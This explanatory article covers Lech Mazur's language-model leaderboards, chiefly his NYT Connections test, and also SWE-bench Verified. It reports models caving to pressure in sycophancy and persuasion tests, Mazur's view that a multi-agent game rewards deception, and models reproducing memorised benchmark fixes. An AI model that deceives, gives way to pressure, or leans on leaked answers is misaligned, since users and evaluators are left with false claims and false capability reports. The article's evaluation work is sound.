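# Lech Mazur's commentary on trends in language-model capability

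## Lech Mazur and how his leaderboards work

Lech Mazur is an independent developer who runs public leaderboards of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. He designs the tests, runs them on new models, and publishes the scores on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The test he cites most often on Hacker News, a technology forum, uses Connections, a daily word puzzle from the *New York Times*. In other tests, models bargain with each other, vote each other out of a game, write short stories, or answer misleading questions about a document.

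Mazur works outside the companies whose models he ranks. On the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, he lists himself as chief executive of Advameg, Inc. and founder of city-data.com, a website of statistics on American towns and cities. He also lists a model for predicting COVID-19 cases by county and an AI assistant for composing melodies. In an early 2025 comment on LessWrong, a forum where AI is often discussed, Mazur wrote that nobody funded his tests and that he made them "mostly out of my own curiosity", rather than to advance capabilities or safety or to publish papers.

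So no lab is paying for a flattering result. The price is that one person picks the puzzles, the prompts and the settings. For a while he was also a contestant: the original Connections leaderboard has an entry for a "multi-turn ensemble", his own unpublished system, which puts several models to work on a puzzle over several rounds of dialogue. (He labelled it as his.)

Mazur posts on X under his own name, on LessWrong, and on Hacker News as zone411. Most of his commentary is very short. In a typical Hacker News comment, after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6 in early 2026, he reported only that the model had improved on Sonnet 4.5 in his Connections test, scoring 57.6 against 49.3, and 55.2 against 47.4 with reasoning switched off. When he gives a verdict, it is also brief. After five tests of Seed 2.0 Pro, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, he called it "decent on them but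 not among the top models".

Mazur also tests new models quickly. His change log for the Connections test shows that he added Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and Meta's Llama 4 on April 5, each on its release day. He has to wait when a developer offers a model only through its own app, because he needs an API, which lets a program send questions to the model. xAI's Grok 3 had no API when it came out in February 2025, so it didn't get a Connections score until April 10.

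As of May 2026, the newest Connections scores in Mazur's comments as zone411 were for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which reached 94.0 at its highest setting. He rarely argues at length, so much of what one might call his view of the field is a reader's inference from his tables.

### The Connections test

infoDOCKET's *Researchers Test AI Systems' Ability to Solve the New York Times Connections* (2024) describes Connections as a game in which the player sorts sixteen words into four groups of four, each with a common theme. The themes rise in difficulty, and the hardest often depends on an uncommon sense of a word or on the word's place in a longer phrase.

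The puzzles are difficult because words can fit in more than one group. In an invented example, eight of the sixteen words are PERCH, PIKE, BASS, SOLE, HEEL, TONGUE, LACE and EYELET. SOLE is both a fish and part of a shoe. It has to go with the fish, because there are four other shoe parts and only three other fish. A solver who picks the first four shoe words in the list will get both groups wrong.

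When Mazur announced the test on LessWrong, around the release of Anthropic's Claude 3 in March 2024, it had 267 puzzles, and GPT-4 Turbo led with a score of 31.0. By April 2025 it had 651 puzzles. He uses three differently worded prompts and gives the words both in capitals and in lower case. He did not tune the wording to suit language models, which probably lowers every model's score but does not deliberately favour any of them. For the original version, he set the "temperature", which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, to zero. The model gets one attempt at the whole puzzle, with no feedback.

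Mazur gives full marks for a solved puzzle and partial credit when a model doesn't solve the whole puzzle. The example here assumes that each correct group earns a quarter of a point, the natural split for a puzzle with four groups. If a model solves five of ten puzzles, gets one group right in three others, and gets nothing right in the last two, it scores 5 + (3 × 0.25) + 0 = 5.75 out of 10, which the leaderboard would show as 57.5.

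Sonnet 4.6's 57.6 is almost exactly that score, but it doesn't necessarily mean the model solved 58% of the puzzles. In the original version, a model could not get exactly three groups right, since the last four words would then form the fourth group. Since February 2025, Mazur has added up to four trick words that belong to no group (he calls this version Extended NYT Connections), so a model can now find three groups, get the fourth wrong, and score 0.75 if each group is worth a quarter. In principle, a model could score 57.6 without solving a single puzzle completely. That's very unlikely, but the true share of solved puzzles could be well below 58%.

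A high score leaves less uncertainty about how many puzzles a model solved completely. If a model completely solves a share *s* of the puzzles and earns at most 0.75 on each of the rest, its score can't exceed *s* + 0.75(1 − *s*). GPT-5.4's best score is 0.94, so if the quarter-point assumption holds, it completely solved between 76% and 94% of the puzzles.

People play under kinder rules. The *Times* lets a player make up to four mistakes and announces when a guess is "one away", meaning that three of the four words belong together. To get a fair comparison, Mazur built a simulation of the human game in March 2025, with the same feedback and the same allowance for mistakes, and ran nine models through it. For the human side he used the newspaper's own figures for December 2024 to February 2025, when the average player solved about 71% of puzzles. (He points out that people who play Connections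 are self-selected and probably better at it than the general population.)

The rules matter a lot. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, scored 54.4 on the original one-attempt test, below the average player's 71%, but under the human rules it was the model closest to the average player. OpenAI's o1 scored 90.7 with one attempt and won 98.9% of its games in the simulation, near the perfect record of the best human players over those months. The puzzle sets differed, so the rules may not account for the whole gap. Still, comparing a Mazur score directly with a human solve rate doesn't show who is better.

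### Terms on the leaderboards

An entry on one of these leaderboards is a model together with its settings, and the settings can matter more than the name. A reasoning model is a language model whose developer trained it to write out a long chain of working before it answers, so that it spends more computation on each question. Many of them have a reasoning effort setting (none, low, medium, high, extra high) that controls how much working the model does. Mazur reports GPT-5.4 separately at no reasoning, medium and extra high, as though it were three models. For Anthropic's models he writes labels like "Thinking 16K", which gives the maximum length of the working, about 16,000 tokens. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

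He also ranks open-weight and closed models together. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek R1 or the Llama models, and run it on their own machines. A closed model, such as Claude or Gemini, is available only through its developer's service. A company can offer both kinds. OpenAI's main models are closed, but its GPT-OSS-120B, which Mazur also tests, is open-weight.

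Saturation and contamination can both spoil a test like Connections. A test is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Contamination occurs when a test's questions or answers appear in a model's training data, which can inflate the model's score. Connections is exposed to contamination because it's a popular daily puzzle and people post the solutions all over the web.

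### The other tests

The thematic generalization test is the benchmark most like Connections. A model sees a few examples of a narrow theme, along with some near misses, and has to pick the one new item that fits the theme. As in Connections, the right answer is set in advance, so scoring requires no judgement.

Mazur's confabulation test checks whether models invent facts. He gives a model a document and asks deliberately misleading questions about it, and any answer the text doesn't support counts as a confabulation. A model could avoid confabulating by declining every question, so he also reports how often models fail to respond when the document contains the answer. A related test covers disinformation, using about 19,000 questions and arguments he derived from articles. One part measures how convincing a model's false arguments are, and the other measures how well a model resists such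 arguments.

Stories have no answer key. For the creative-writing test Mazur relies on LLM judges, language models that grade or compare the outputs of other models; since April 2026 they compare two stories written to the same brief, and he turns many such verdicts into a pairwise rating, a score computed from head-to-head comparisons and not from marks given to each story alone. He knows that judges of this kind can be bad. When he introduced the confabulation test, Mazur complained that a popular rival leaderboard used "a highly inaccurate model-based evaluation" of summaries. With documents he could mostly get around the problem. With fiction it's hard to see what else one person could do at that scale. (There is also a test of divergent thinking in writing.)

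Some of Mazur's leaderboards score models on games they play with each other. In PACT, models haggle as buyer and seller over several rounds. BAZAAR puts them in a simulated competitive market. In the public goods game, each player decides how much to contribute to a common pot and whether to punish others.

In Mazur's *Multi-Agent Step Race Benchmark*, three models exchange public messages, and then each secretly picks 1, 3 or 5 steps. Models that pick the same number collide and don't move, so if two pick 5 and the third picks 3, only the third moves. The first model to reach the finish line, set between 16 and 24 steps, wins. Mazur feeds the results into TrueSkill, a rating system Microsoft built for online games, which raises the winners' ratings, lowers the losers' and tracks how uncertain each rating is.

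He also enters a few simple scripts that never send a message, to see how much talking helps. On the leaderboard as it stood around December 2025, after 5,185 matches, GPT-5 came first with a rating of 5.49. "Silent Greedy", a script that picks 5 every time, came 26th of 75, above GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on. In a three-player game, an average contestant should win a third of the time, but Silent Greedy won 42% of its games. This is a reason for caution about calling Step Race a pure test of social skill, because a script that ignores the conversation can do rather well. The order of the top four models is also uncertain, since their ratings lie within half a point of each other and each has an uncertainty of about 0.7.

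The Elimination Game resembles a reality-television contest. Under the rules in Mazur's *Elimination Game Benchmark*, eight models make short public statements, pair off for private messages, and then vote in secret to remove one player. This repeats until two are left, and a jury of the eliminated players picks the winner. So this game also has a kind of LLM judge, but the jurors were contestants themselves, and a finalist may have betrayed them.

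In a snapshot from about March 2025, GPT-4.5 ranked first in the Elimination Game and o1 ranked ninth. On Extended NYT Connections the following month, o1 scored 70.8 and GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, scored 34.2. Both gaps are far too large to be noise. Skill at the puzzle evidently didn't carry over to surviving the votes, so a claim that a model "leads Mazur's benchmarks" means little unless one knows which benchmark.

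In the early 2025 comment on LessWrong, Mazur sorted the eight tests he then had by what would happen if developers trained their models to do well on them. He judged that better scores on Step Race, or on producing disinformation, would probably be bad for safety, because a model has to learn to deceive. He rated Connections and thematic generalization as somewhat negative, since gains on them mean more capable models generally. He thought the two writing tests were probably harmless. He counted progress on the public goods game, on resisting disinformation and on confabulation as good for safety.

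In the first half of 2026, Mazur announced two later tests on Hacker News that measure how easily a model gives way. The sycophancy test checks whether a model sides with whoever is telling the story. Mazur swaps the sides and checks whether the model's answers stay consistent when the narrator changes, so a model that merely favours one viewpoint isn't marked down, and the test needs no outside answer key. The persuasion test measures whether a model changes its position under pressure over a longer conversation. A model can pass one test and fail the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, usually disagreed with the narrator at first but changed its position very easily when pushed.

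## Reasoning models and the jump in puzzle scores

Through most of 2024, newer language models did no better at Connections than older ones. GPT-4 Turbo led in March with 31.0 on 267 puzzles. Mazur then enlarged the set to 436, and GPT-4 Turbo's score fell to 28.3, probably because the earliest puzzles were easier, as he notes they were. Three newer models scored lower than that in his *NYT Connections LLM Benchmark* (2024): the November 2024 version of GPT-4o (27.9), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (26.3) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (25.9).

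Mazur got higher scores by making models work together. His ensemble scored 34.9 at first and 37.8 later, compared with 26.5 for that summer's GPT-4o. So extra computation on each puzzle could already add about eleven points, though it made the system slower and more expensive.

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. It scored 87.1 on the 436 puzzles, 59 points above GPT-4 Turbo. That gap is about three times the one between GPT-4 Turbo and the weakest model in the table. *LLMs as Method Actors* (2024), which tested o1-preview on the same kind of puzzle, reports that the *New York Times* had told its readers that not even artificial intelligence could reliably solve the game.

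### Why o1-preview did so much better

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which strengthens the kinds of reasoning that lead to right answers. This would help with Connections because the model can work through possible groups at length, instead of answering at once and committing to its first group before checking the remaining words. For example, it can try SOLE among the shoe parts, find that the fish group is now one word short, and go back.

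Asking an ordinary model to explain its steps helps much less. *Connecting the Dots* (Samadarshi, Mustafa and colleagues, EMNLP 2024) tested five models on 438 puzzles from June 2023 to August 2024, which must overlap heavily with Mazur's 436. Each model got three worked examples, some playing tips and an instruction to reason step by step. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completely solved 18% of the puzzles.

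That 18% is lower than Mazur's score for the same model because it counts only perfect solutions, while Mazur gives partial credit. He has explained on LessWrong that one correct line followed by a mistake earns 0.25. Samadarshi and colleagues also report averages for 100 of the puzzles, on which Claude got 1.52 of the four groups right. At a quarter of a point per group, that comes to 38 on a scale like Mazur's, well above the 24.4 he first recorded for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The examples and tips probably account for much of the difference, since Mazur gives neither. Good prompting may therefore have added about a dozen points, which still left Claude nearly 50 points short of o1-preview.

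The jump varied across reasoning models, though. OpenAI's smaller o1-mini scored 42.2, only a little above Mazur's ensemble. DeepSeek R1 scored 54.4 and o3-mini 72.4. Google's first "thinking" version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 18.6, slightly below the plain version's 20.0 (its answers sometimes hit a length limit), and a revised version a few weeks later scored 37.0. Something about o1-preview suited this puzzle. *LLMs as Method Actors* relays a report that OpenAI employees, while developing o1-preview, pointed to its Connections results as proof that it could reason. If so, people at OpenAI were paying attention to the puzzle before Mazur ran his test, and the score of 87.1 may overstate the model's general reasoning ability.

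### The GPT-4.5 remark

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025. It was a very large model without reasoning training, so it was a fair test of how far size alone could go. Mazur reported on LessWrong that it beat GPT-4o on four of his tests: confabulation, creative writing, thematic generalization and Extended NYT Connections. He had introduced the extended Connections test that month as a harder version because o1 had nearly reached the maximum score on the original. He added that GPT-4.5 was huge and expensive, and that without reasoning models people would by then have been talking about progress "slowing down".

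The Connections scores partly support his view. On the extended test, GPT-4.5 got 34.2 and the February 2025 version of GPT-4o got 22.7. o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model, got 53.6 at medium effort, and o1 got 70.8. QwQ, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba with only 32 billion parameters, came within three points of GPT-4.5.

But 34.2 is also nearly double the 17.8 of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and it put GPT-4.5 about nine points ahead of every other model without reasoning. Anyone who had only the non-reasoning rows of Mazur's table would have seen the best score rise faster in those months than it had during 2024. The complaint about a slowdown depends on the price. (It's also a claim about what people would have been saying, which no leaderboard can settle.)

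A broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, gives the remark firmer support. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, produces the index by combining results from many benchmarks into one number. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by 14 points a year overall, but by only 6 among non-reasoning models. Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the index grew 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Dividing 14 by 1.9 gives an earlier pace of roughly 7 points a year. By that estimate, non-reasoning models since late 2024 have improved a little more slowly than the whole field did before, so Mazur's "slowing down" seems about right, though these models are still improving.

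There are a few reasons to be cautious about this. Epoch's break falls five months before o1-preview came out, so reasoning models can't be the whole cause of the acceleration unless the date is wrong. Labs also moved money and staff into reasoning. Without that option, they would presumably have built more and better non-reasoning models and gained more than 6 points a year. Finally, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to verify, and most of what people want from a chatbot is of that kind.

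### One model at several efforts

Comparing o1 with GPT-4.5 mixes up reasoning with everything else that differs between two models. A cleaner test is to run one model at several reasoning efforts. Mazur has done this with three of OpenAI's models on the extended test:

| Model | None or minimal | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 27.3 | 65.4 | 72.2 | 77.0 | – |
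| GPT-5.2 | 28.1 | – | 71.4 | – | 88.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.8 | – | 92.0 | – | 94.0 |

GPT-5 gains 49.7 points between minimal and high reasoning effort, 38.1 of them between minimal and low. GPT-5.4 makes nearly all of its gain by medium effort. Most of the improvement evidently comes from doing some reasoning, and additional reasoning adds much less.

The left-hand column supports the GPT-4.5 remark rather well. With no reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 32.8 in 2026. GPT-4.5 had scored 34.2 a year earlier. Mazur has added puzzles in the meantime, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but there's no sign here of OpenAI's models getting better at answering Connections straight off. The big improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 was at medium effort, where the score rose by more than 20 points. (Effort settings are labels, not fixed amounts of computation, and it's possible that "medium" simply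 means more working in the newer model.)

The BAAI FlagEval team, a Chinese evaluation group, independently found the same pattern. For the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), the team collected 31 ordinary Connections puzzles published from May 2025 onwards and ran each model four times on each puzzle. GPT-5 scored 8.1 at minimal reasoning effort, 88.7 at low, 93.5 at medium and 94.4 at high. GPT-5 mini scored 4.8 at minimal, 66.9 at low and 89.5 at high.

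Partial credit is the most likely reason GPT-5 at minimal effort scored 27.3 with Mazur but only 8.1 in the FlagEval results, even though Mazur's puzzles have extra trick words and ought to be harder. Every Connections percentage in the FlagEval results corresponds to a whole number of solved puzzles out of 124 (31 puzzles, four runs), so the FlagEval team evidently gave no credit for partly solved puzzles. If GPT-5 at minimal effort completely solves about one ordinary puzzle in twelve, most of its score with Mazur must come from quarter points for the easy groups. His scoring therefore understates the gap between reasoning and not reasoning in the share of puzzles solved completely.

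In the FlagEval team's tests with images, GPT-5 behaved so differently at minimal effort that they suspect OpenAI was sending those questions to a different and probably smaller model. If they are right, the first column for GPT-5 shows another model's results, and some of the 38-point difference comes from the change of model rather than from reasoning.

More reasoning effort doesn't help every model either. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B scored between 46 and 50 on the FlagEval puzzles at all three of its effort settings. Connections is also close to a best case for reasoning, so its scores alone exaggerate how much reasoning models have changed. On the same team's college course questions, GPT-5 rose from 40.9 at minimal effort to 69.5 at low, a large gain but far smaller than the 80 points on Connections. On instructions spread over several turns of conversation, it hardly improved,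 from 90.9 to 91.3. Turning reasoning on made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly worse at following precise formatting instructions.

Mazur's other tests do show some benefit from reasoning. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, he ran it with and without thinking on Connections and two other tests. On the other two, thinking moved it from 6th place to 1st and from 4th to 2nd.

### Claude's shrinking gain

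Anthropic's later models gained little from reasoning, unlike the OpenAI pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 2.4 points, scoring 55.2 with reasoning off and 57.6 with it on. Sonnet 4.5 gained 1.9 and Opus 4.5 gained 2.5. Earlier Claude models gained much more from reasoning on the same test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 14.4 points, going from 19.2 to 33.6, and Opus 4.1 gained 21.7.

Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4.6, the gap narrowed because the score without thinking rose by 36 points, nearly tripling, while the score with thinking rose by 24. Taken at face value, this is the best evidence against Mazur's remark in his own data, because Anthropic's models improved greatly in a year with reasoning switched off.

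The underlying models may have improved, with habits that Anthropic trained into their long reasoning now carrying over to direct answers. Other evidence that models are getting better at answering directly makes this plausible, up to a point. For *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, using prompts and output constraints to stop them writing any reasoning before the answer. The length of task models can complete this way, measured by how long it takes a person, has doubled about every year since 2019.

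Alternatively, Sonnet 4.6 may still be reasoning in the "no reasoning" setting. Turning off the thinking mode removes the separate block of working, but the model can still work through the puzzle in its answer. On another set of word puzzles, the FlagEval team found that models with thinking turned off often wrote extremely long answers that went through one possible category after another. This may explain an odd result in the team's Connections scores. The non-thinking version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B from July 2025 scored 70.2, while the thinking version scored 50.8. An earlier Qwen3-235B, which used one model for both modes, had gained 27 points from thinking. If Claude's newer models also reason in the answer, both of Mazur's rows for Sonnet 4.6 include reasoning, and a difference of 2.4 points is about what one would expect.

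Mazur also limited Sonnet 4.6 to 16,000 tokens of thinking, and a model that runs short may do no better than one that doesn't think at all. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the fixed budget with "adaptive thinking", in which the model adjusts how much it thinks. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, found that Opus 4.6 used 58 million output tokens in this mode on its standard tests, compared with 29 million for Opus 4.5 with thinking and 130 million for GPT-5.2 at extra high effort. Opus 4.6 scored 94.7 on Extended Connections, according to Mazur's figures in *Opus 4.7 Part 2 Capabilities and Reactions*. That is far above Sonnet 4.6, though Opus is also the bigger model.

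The budget can't be the full explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same 16,000-token limit and still gained 14.4 points. A tight limit might explain why Sonnet 4.6 with thinking is so far behind GPT-5.4, but not why Sonnet 4.6 without thinking leads GPT-5.4 without reasoning by 55.2 to 32.8. The reason for that lead must be a better underlying model or working written out in the answer, and the scores alone can't separate the two. Redwood's method could, by making Sonnet 4.6 print only the groups and measuring how much of the 55.2 remains.

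### Comparisons with people

The average *Times* player solved 71% of puzzles from December 2024 to February 2025, but the share of players who succeeded ranged from 39% on the hardest day to 98% on the easiest.

With swings like that, a single day's puzzle is very weak evidence of a solver's ability, human or not. In *OpenAI's Most Advanced AI Release Stumped by New York Times Word Game*, Al-Sibai reported for the news site Futurism that the economist Gary Smith had given o1 that day's puzzle and it had failed. It grouped "boot", "umbrella", "blanket" and "pant" as clothing or accessories. When Smith ran the same words again, it grouped "breeze", "puff", "broad" and "picnic" as types of movement or air. Models from Google, Anthropic and Microsoft failed too. Al-Sibai took this as a sign that OpenAI was nowhere near human-level AI.

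Given Mazur's numbers, we should expect failures like this one. On the original test, with a single attempt per puzzle, o1 scored 90.7. If its answers used every word exactly once, an unsolved puzzle could earn at most half a point, for two correct groups, so o1 completely solved between 81% and 91% of the puzzles. At that rate, it would fail between one day in eleven and one day in five. Smith's second run doesn't add much, since a puzzle that misleads a model once is likely to mislead it again. The groupings are silly, and they fairly illustrate how o1 fails, but they don't show how often it does.

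The academic comparisons also suffer from small samples. *NYT-Connections* (2024), another study of the puzzle from before reasoning models were common, reported that GPT-4 performed nearly 30% below humans, but it tested only three people. Samadarshi and colleagues had 17 volunteers, all friends or acquaintances of the researchers. The 12 novices played 100 of the games between them, and the 5 regular players played 50.

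A great advantage of their study is that people and models each got one attempt at the whole puzzle. The novices averaged 1.37 correct groups out of four, slightly fewer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same games. The experts, five keen players, averaged 3.06 and completely solved a little over 60% of their puzzles. That is a smaller share than the *Times*'s average player solves with four mistakes allowed, which suggests how much the extra chances help.

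The experts' 3.06 groups out of four is about 77 on a scale like Mazur's. The novices score 34, a little above GPT-4 Turbo. o1-preview scored 87.1 under the same one-attempt rule, on puzzles from the same period, so it seems to have beaten these experts by about ten points only months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored far below them. Five people are too few to represent experts in general, but their result is a better comparison for a one-attempt score than the 71% figure.

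Mazur treats the perfect records of the best *Times* players as a higher standard than o1's 98.9% under the simulated human rules. The difference is apparently a single loss, since the three months had 90 daily puzzles and 98.9% of 90 is 89. A player with a 98.9% chance of winning each day would still finish the three months with a perfect record more than a third of the time, and the perfect records are picked from a great many *Times* players. Mazur suggests that counting the mistakes a model makes before it solves each puzzle might show whether it is superhuman at Connections.

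## Saturated tests, leaked answers and fresh puzzles

o1 scored 90.7 on the original Connections test, which left fewer than ten points for measuring better models, and OpenAI's o3 was coming. On February 4, 2025, Mazur replaced the test with the extended version. Mazur cited saturation and a flaw in the rules. A solver needed to know only three of the categories, because the remaining words had to form the fourth.

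### What the trick words change

With four trick words added, eight words remain after three correct groups, and the number of ways to choose four of them is

8! / (4! × 4!) = 70.

A solver who doesn't know the last theme therefore has a one in 70 chance of guessing the group, whereas success was certain without the trick words. Mazur adds up to four of these words, so some puzzles are easier. One trick word leaves 5 possible choices, two leave 15 and three leave 35. These odds matter little to a solver who recognises the theme and doesn't need to guess.

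The extra words also make the puzzle harder at an earlier stage. There are about 2.6 million ways to sort sixteen words into four groups of four, and adding four words that belong to no group raises that to about 12.7 billion.

The table gives scores from Mazur's original and extended leaderboards as of April 2025. The last column covers only the newest 100 puzzles in the extended version.

| Model | Original | Extended | Newest 100 |
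|---|---:|---:|---:|
| o1 | 90.7 | 70.8 | 70.2 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 54.1 | 49.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 54.4 | 38.6 | 37.8 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 26.5 | 17.8 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 26.3 | 16.2 | 18.8 |

o1 lost 19.9 points in the redesign, o3-mini 18.8 and R1 15.8. It's tempting to put all of this down to the loss of the free fourth group, but the arithmetic doesn't work. The free group only ever helped on puzzles that a model solved completely, and it was worth a quarter of a point each time. R1 scored 54.4 on the original test, so it completely solved at most 54.4% of the puzzles, and losing the free group could cost it at most 54.4 × 0.25 = 13.6 points. For o3-mini the most is 18.1. Both models lost more than that, and even those maximums assume that the model finished every solved puzzle by elimination, which is hard to believe.

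So either the trick words also spoiled some of the first three groups, or the 215 puzzles Mazur had added by late March were harder than the old ones, or both. Running the extended version on only the old 436 puzzles would show how much each contributed.

Mazur found that the redesign changed the rankings little. This is reassuring, because a large change would have made it unclear which version measured the right thing.

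### The new ceiling

The extra room for higher scores didn't last. On March 21, less than seven weeks after the redesign, Mazur added o1-pro, a version of o1 that spends more computation on each answer, and it scored 82.5. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 96.8, well above the 90.7 at which Mazur had abandoned the original test. Because each puzzle is scored in quarter points, this means the model completely solved at least 87% of them.

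Cheaper models followed quickly. In a comment evidently about Gemini 3 Flash, Google's budget model, zone411 reported a score of 92.0, up from 25.2 for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Differences between the top scores no longer mean much. Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 at extra high effort all score between 94.0 and 96.8. On a test of about 650 puzzles, random variation in which puzzles are chosen gives a score near 95 a standard error of up to 0.9 points, so the 0.7-point gap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 is too small to rank them. Some of the remaining misses may be due to flawed puzzles. Mazur double-checks that no trick word fits any category in its puzzle, but a few of the thousands of added words probably do.

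The test still clearly separates lower-scoring models such as Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 without reasoning, neither of which is near the ceiling. But it can no longer show how much better the next leading model is, because that model can beat Gemini 3 Pro by at most 3.2 points. Adding more trick words might not help much. Eight of them would raise the number of possible choices for the last group from 70 to 495, but that makes no difference to a model that recognises the theme.

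### The newest 100 puzzles

To guard against contamination, Mazur calculates a separate score on only the newest 100 puzzles, which are less likely to be in a model's training data. A new Connections puzzle appears every day, so in the spring 2025 table those 100 probably ran from about mid-December 2024 to late March 2025. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o can't have been trained on any of them.

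o1 barely moved, from 70.8 to 70.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 4.3 points and the August GPT-4o by 5.8, which is a third of its score. Mazur warns against reading such a fall as proof of contamination, because the first puzzles were easier and any model might do worse on later ones.

His own table suggests that difficulty had only a small effect. Scores fell by an average of 0.8 points across all 46 entries, with 28 falling, 17 rising and one staying the same. Llama 3.1 405B, which came out in July 2024 and can't have seen the new puzzles either, gained 2.6 points on them. That would be strange if the new puzzles were much harder for all models.

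Chance is a bigger problem. Every score in the newest-100 table is a multiple of a quarter, allowing for rounding, which is what one counted answer to each of 100 puzzles would produce. If a model's average score per puzzle is *m*, on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard error on 100 puzzles is at most

√(*m*(1 − *m*)) / 10.

That comes to 5 points for a model scoring 50, 4.6 for one scoring 70 and 3.2 for one scoring 12. Partial credit narrows the spread of scores, so the true errors are smaller, but probably still two to four points.

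The full score also includes the newest 100 puzzles, which hides part of any difference between old and new puzzles. On the other 551 puzzles, o1 averaged 70.9, Gemini 2.5 Pro 54.9 and the August GPT-4o 18.9. The gaps between old and new puzzles are 0.7 points for o1 (standard error at most 5.0), 5.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (at most 5.4) and 6.9 for GPT-4o (at most 3.7).

Gemini's fall could easily be luck. GPT-4o's is harder to explain that way, and the November 2024 version fell further, from 18.7 to 12.0. But the two GPT-4o versions are closely related and likely to fail the same puzzles, so their falls are hardly separate evidence, and among 46 entries a few will always look suspicious by chance. I think GPT-4o may have remembered some old answers, but if it did, they didn't help much, since it still scored under 18.

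The check shows that o1 can't owe most of its 70 points to memory, because it did about as well on puzzles that appeared after its release. The check can't rule out a smaller benefit of several points. It is also weaker for later models, because a puzzle that was new in March 2025 may be in the training data of a model released that autumn. The fresh set is clean for a given model only if every puzzle in it came out after that model's training data ends, so the set has to be updated for newer models. In a thread on zone411's 2026 scores, a reader asked whether he included puzzles from before the cutoff. The main score includes them, since it covers the whole set.

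The check also wouldn't catch a lab that trained its model on thousands of invented puzzles in the style of Connections, because that would raise scores on old and new puzzles alike. Such training would make the score a poorer guide to anything besides Connections, though it isn't contamination in the strict sense.

A more precise version would split the puzzles at each model's cutoff, then compare models with different cutoffs on the same puzzles, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. The FlagEval results offer some outside support, since GPT-5 did very well there on recent puzzles only.

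### The argument over Grok 4

In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, and Mazur reported on Hacker News that it led his extended test. Another commenter asked how likely it was that the puzzles had been in the training data. Someone guessed 95% because Connections was popular and had been running for two years, but admitted that the number was made up.

A third commenter objected that if reading the answers was cheating, every model was surely cheating, and asked why the others hadn't done as well. The objection has some force, because exposure that all models share equally can't explain why one of them leads. But a lab that collected more puzzle pages, or trained on them more often, would gain an advantage unrelated to reasoning. Someone also replied that a database query could score 100% by looking up the answers, and nobody would call it more capable than a language model.

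Mazur answered that the exact questions were almost certainly not in the training data, because he adds words to each puzzle and doesn't publish them alongside the originals. He acknowledged a slight chance that a developer had trained on his earlier API requests. He also said that Grok 4 still led on the newest 100 puzzles.

The trick words are weaker protection against memorization than they seem, because a model that remembers the four original groups can pick them out of twenty words as easily as out of sixteen. Grok 4's lead on new puzzles is better evidence and makes it unlikely that the model was ahead only because it remembered old solutions. But Mazur gave no figure in the reply, so readers can't tell how far its score fell.

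The answers to new puzzles also spread quickly. In a demonstration that xAI published with the launch, a user asks Grok 4 to find a popular post about a crazy word puzzle involving legs. The model searches X and finds posts from around July 7 and 8 about Connections puzzle 756, in which one group hid words like "toe", "calf", "knee" and "shin". It then searches for the puzzle's answers. The demonstration shows that the solutions were circulating within days, where any later crawl of the web could pick them up, though it isn't evidence that xAI trained on them.

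### SWE-bench Verified

The same two problems affected a far more influential test, SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must fix the code behind 500 real bug reports from twelve open-source Python projects. OpenAI published it in August 2024, after engineers had reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, and developers across the industry used it to advertise their models. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the test, and it advised others to stop too.

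The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the slow progress was due to the models or the test. It had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. Some of the automatic checks required details that the bug report didn't mention. For example, one problem's checks imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that gave the function another name would fail. Other checks tested for features that the report hadn't asked for.

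That percentage applies to problems chosen because o3 struggled with them, so it can't be extrapolated to the whole test. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score 83.6%, and the record was already 80.9%. The test may have had almost no room left for legitimate improvement, although the record was 19 points below a perfect score.

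OpenAI also found leaks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them used knowledge of a later release of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns each to draw out memorized material. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number.

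OpenAI competes on this test, so it is hardly a neutral judge, but it reported leaks in its own model as well as its rivals'. Epoch AI also labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* results page.

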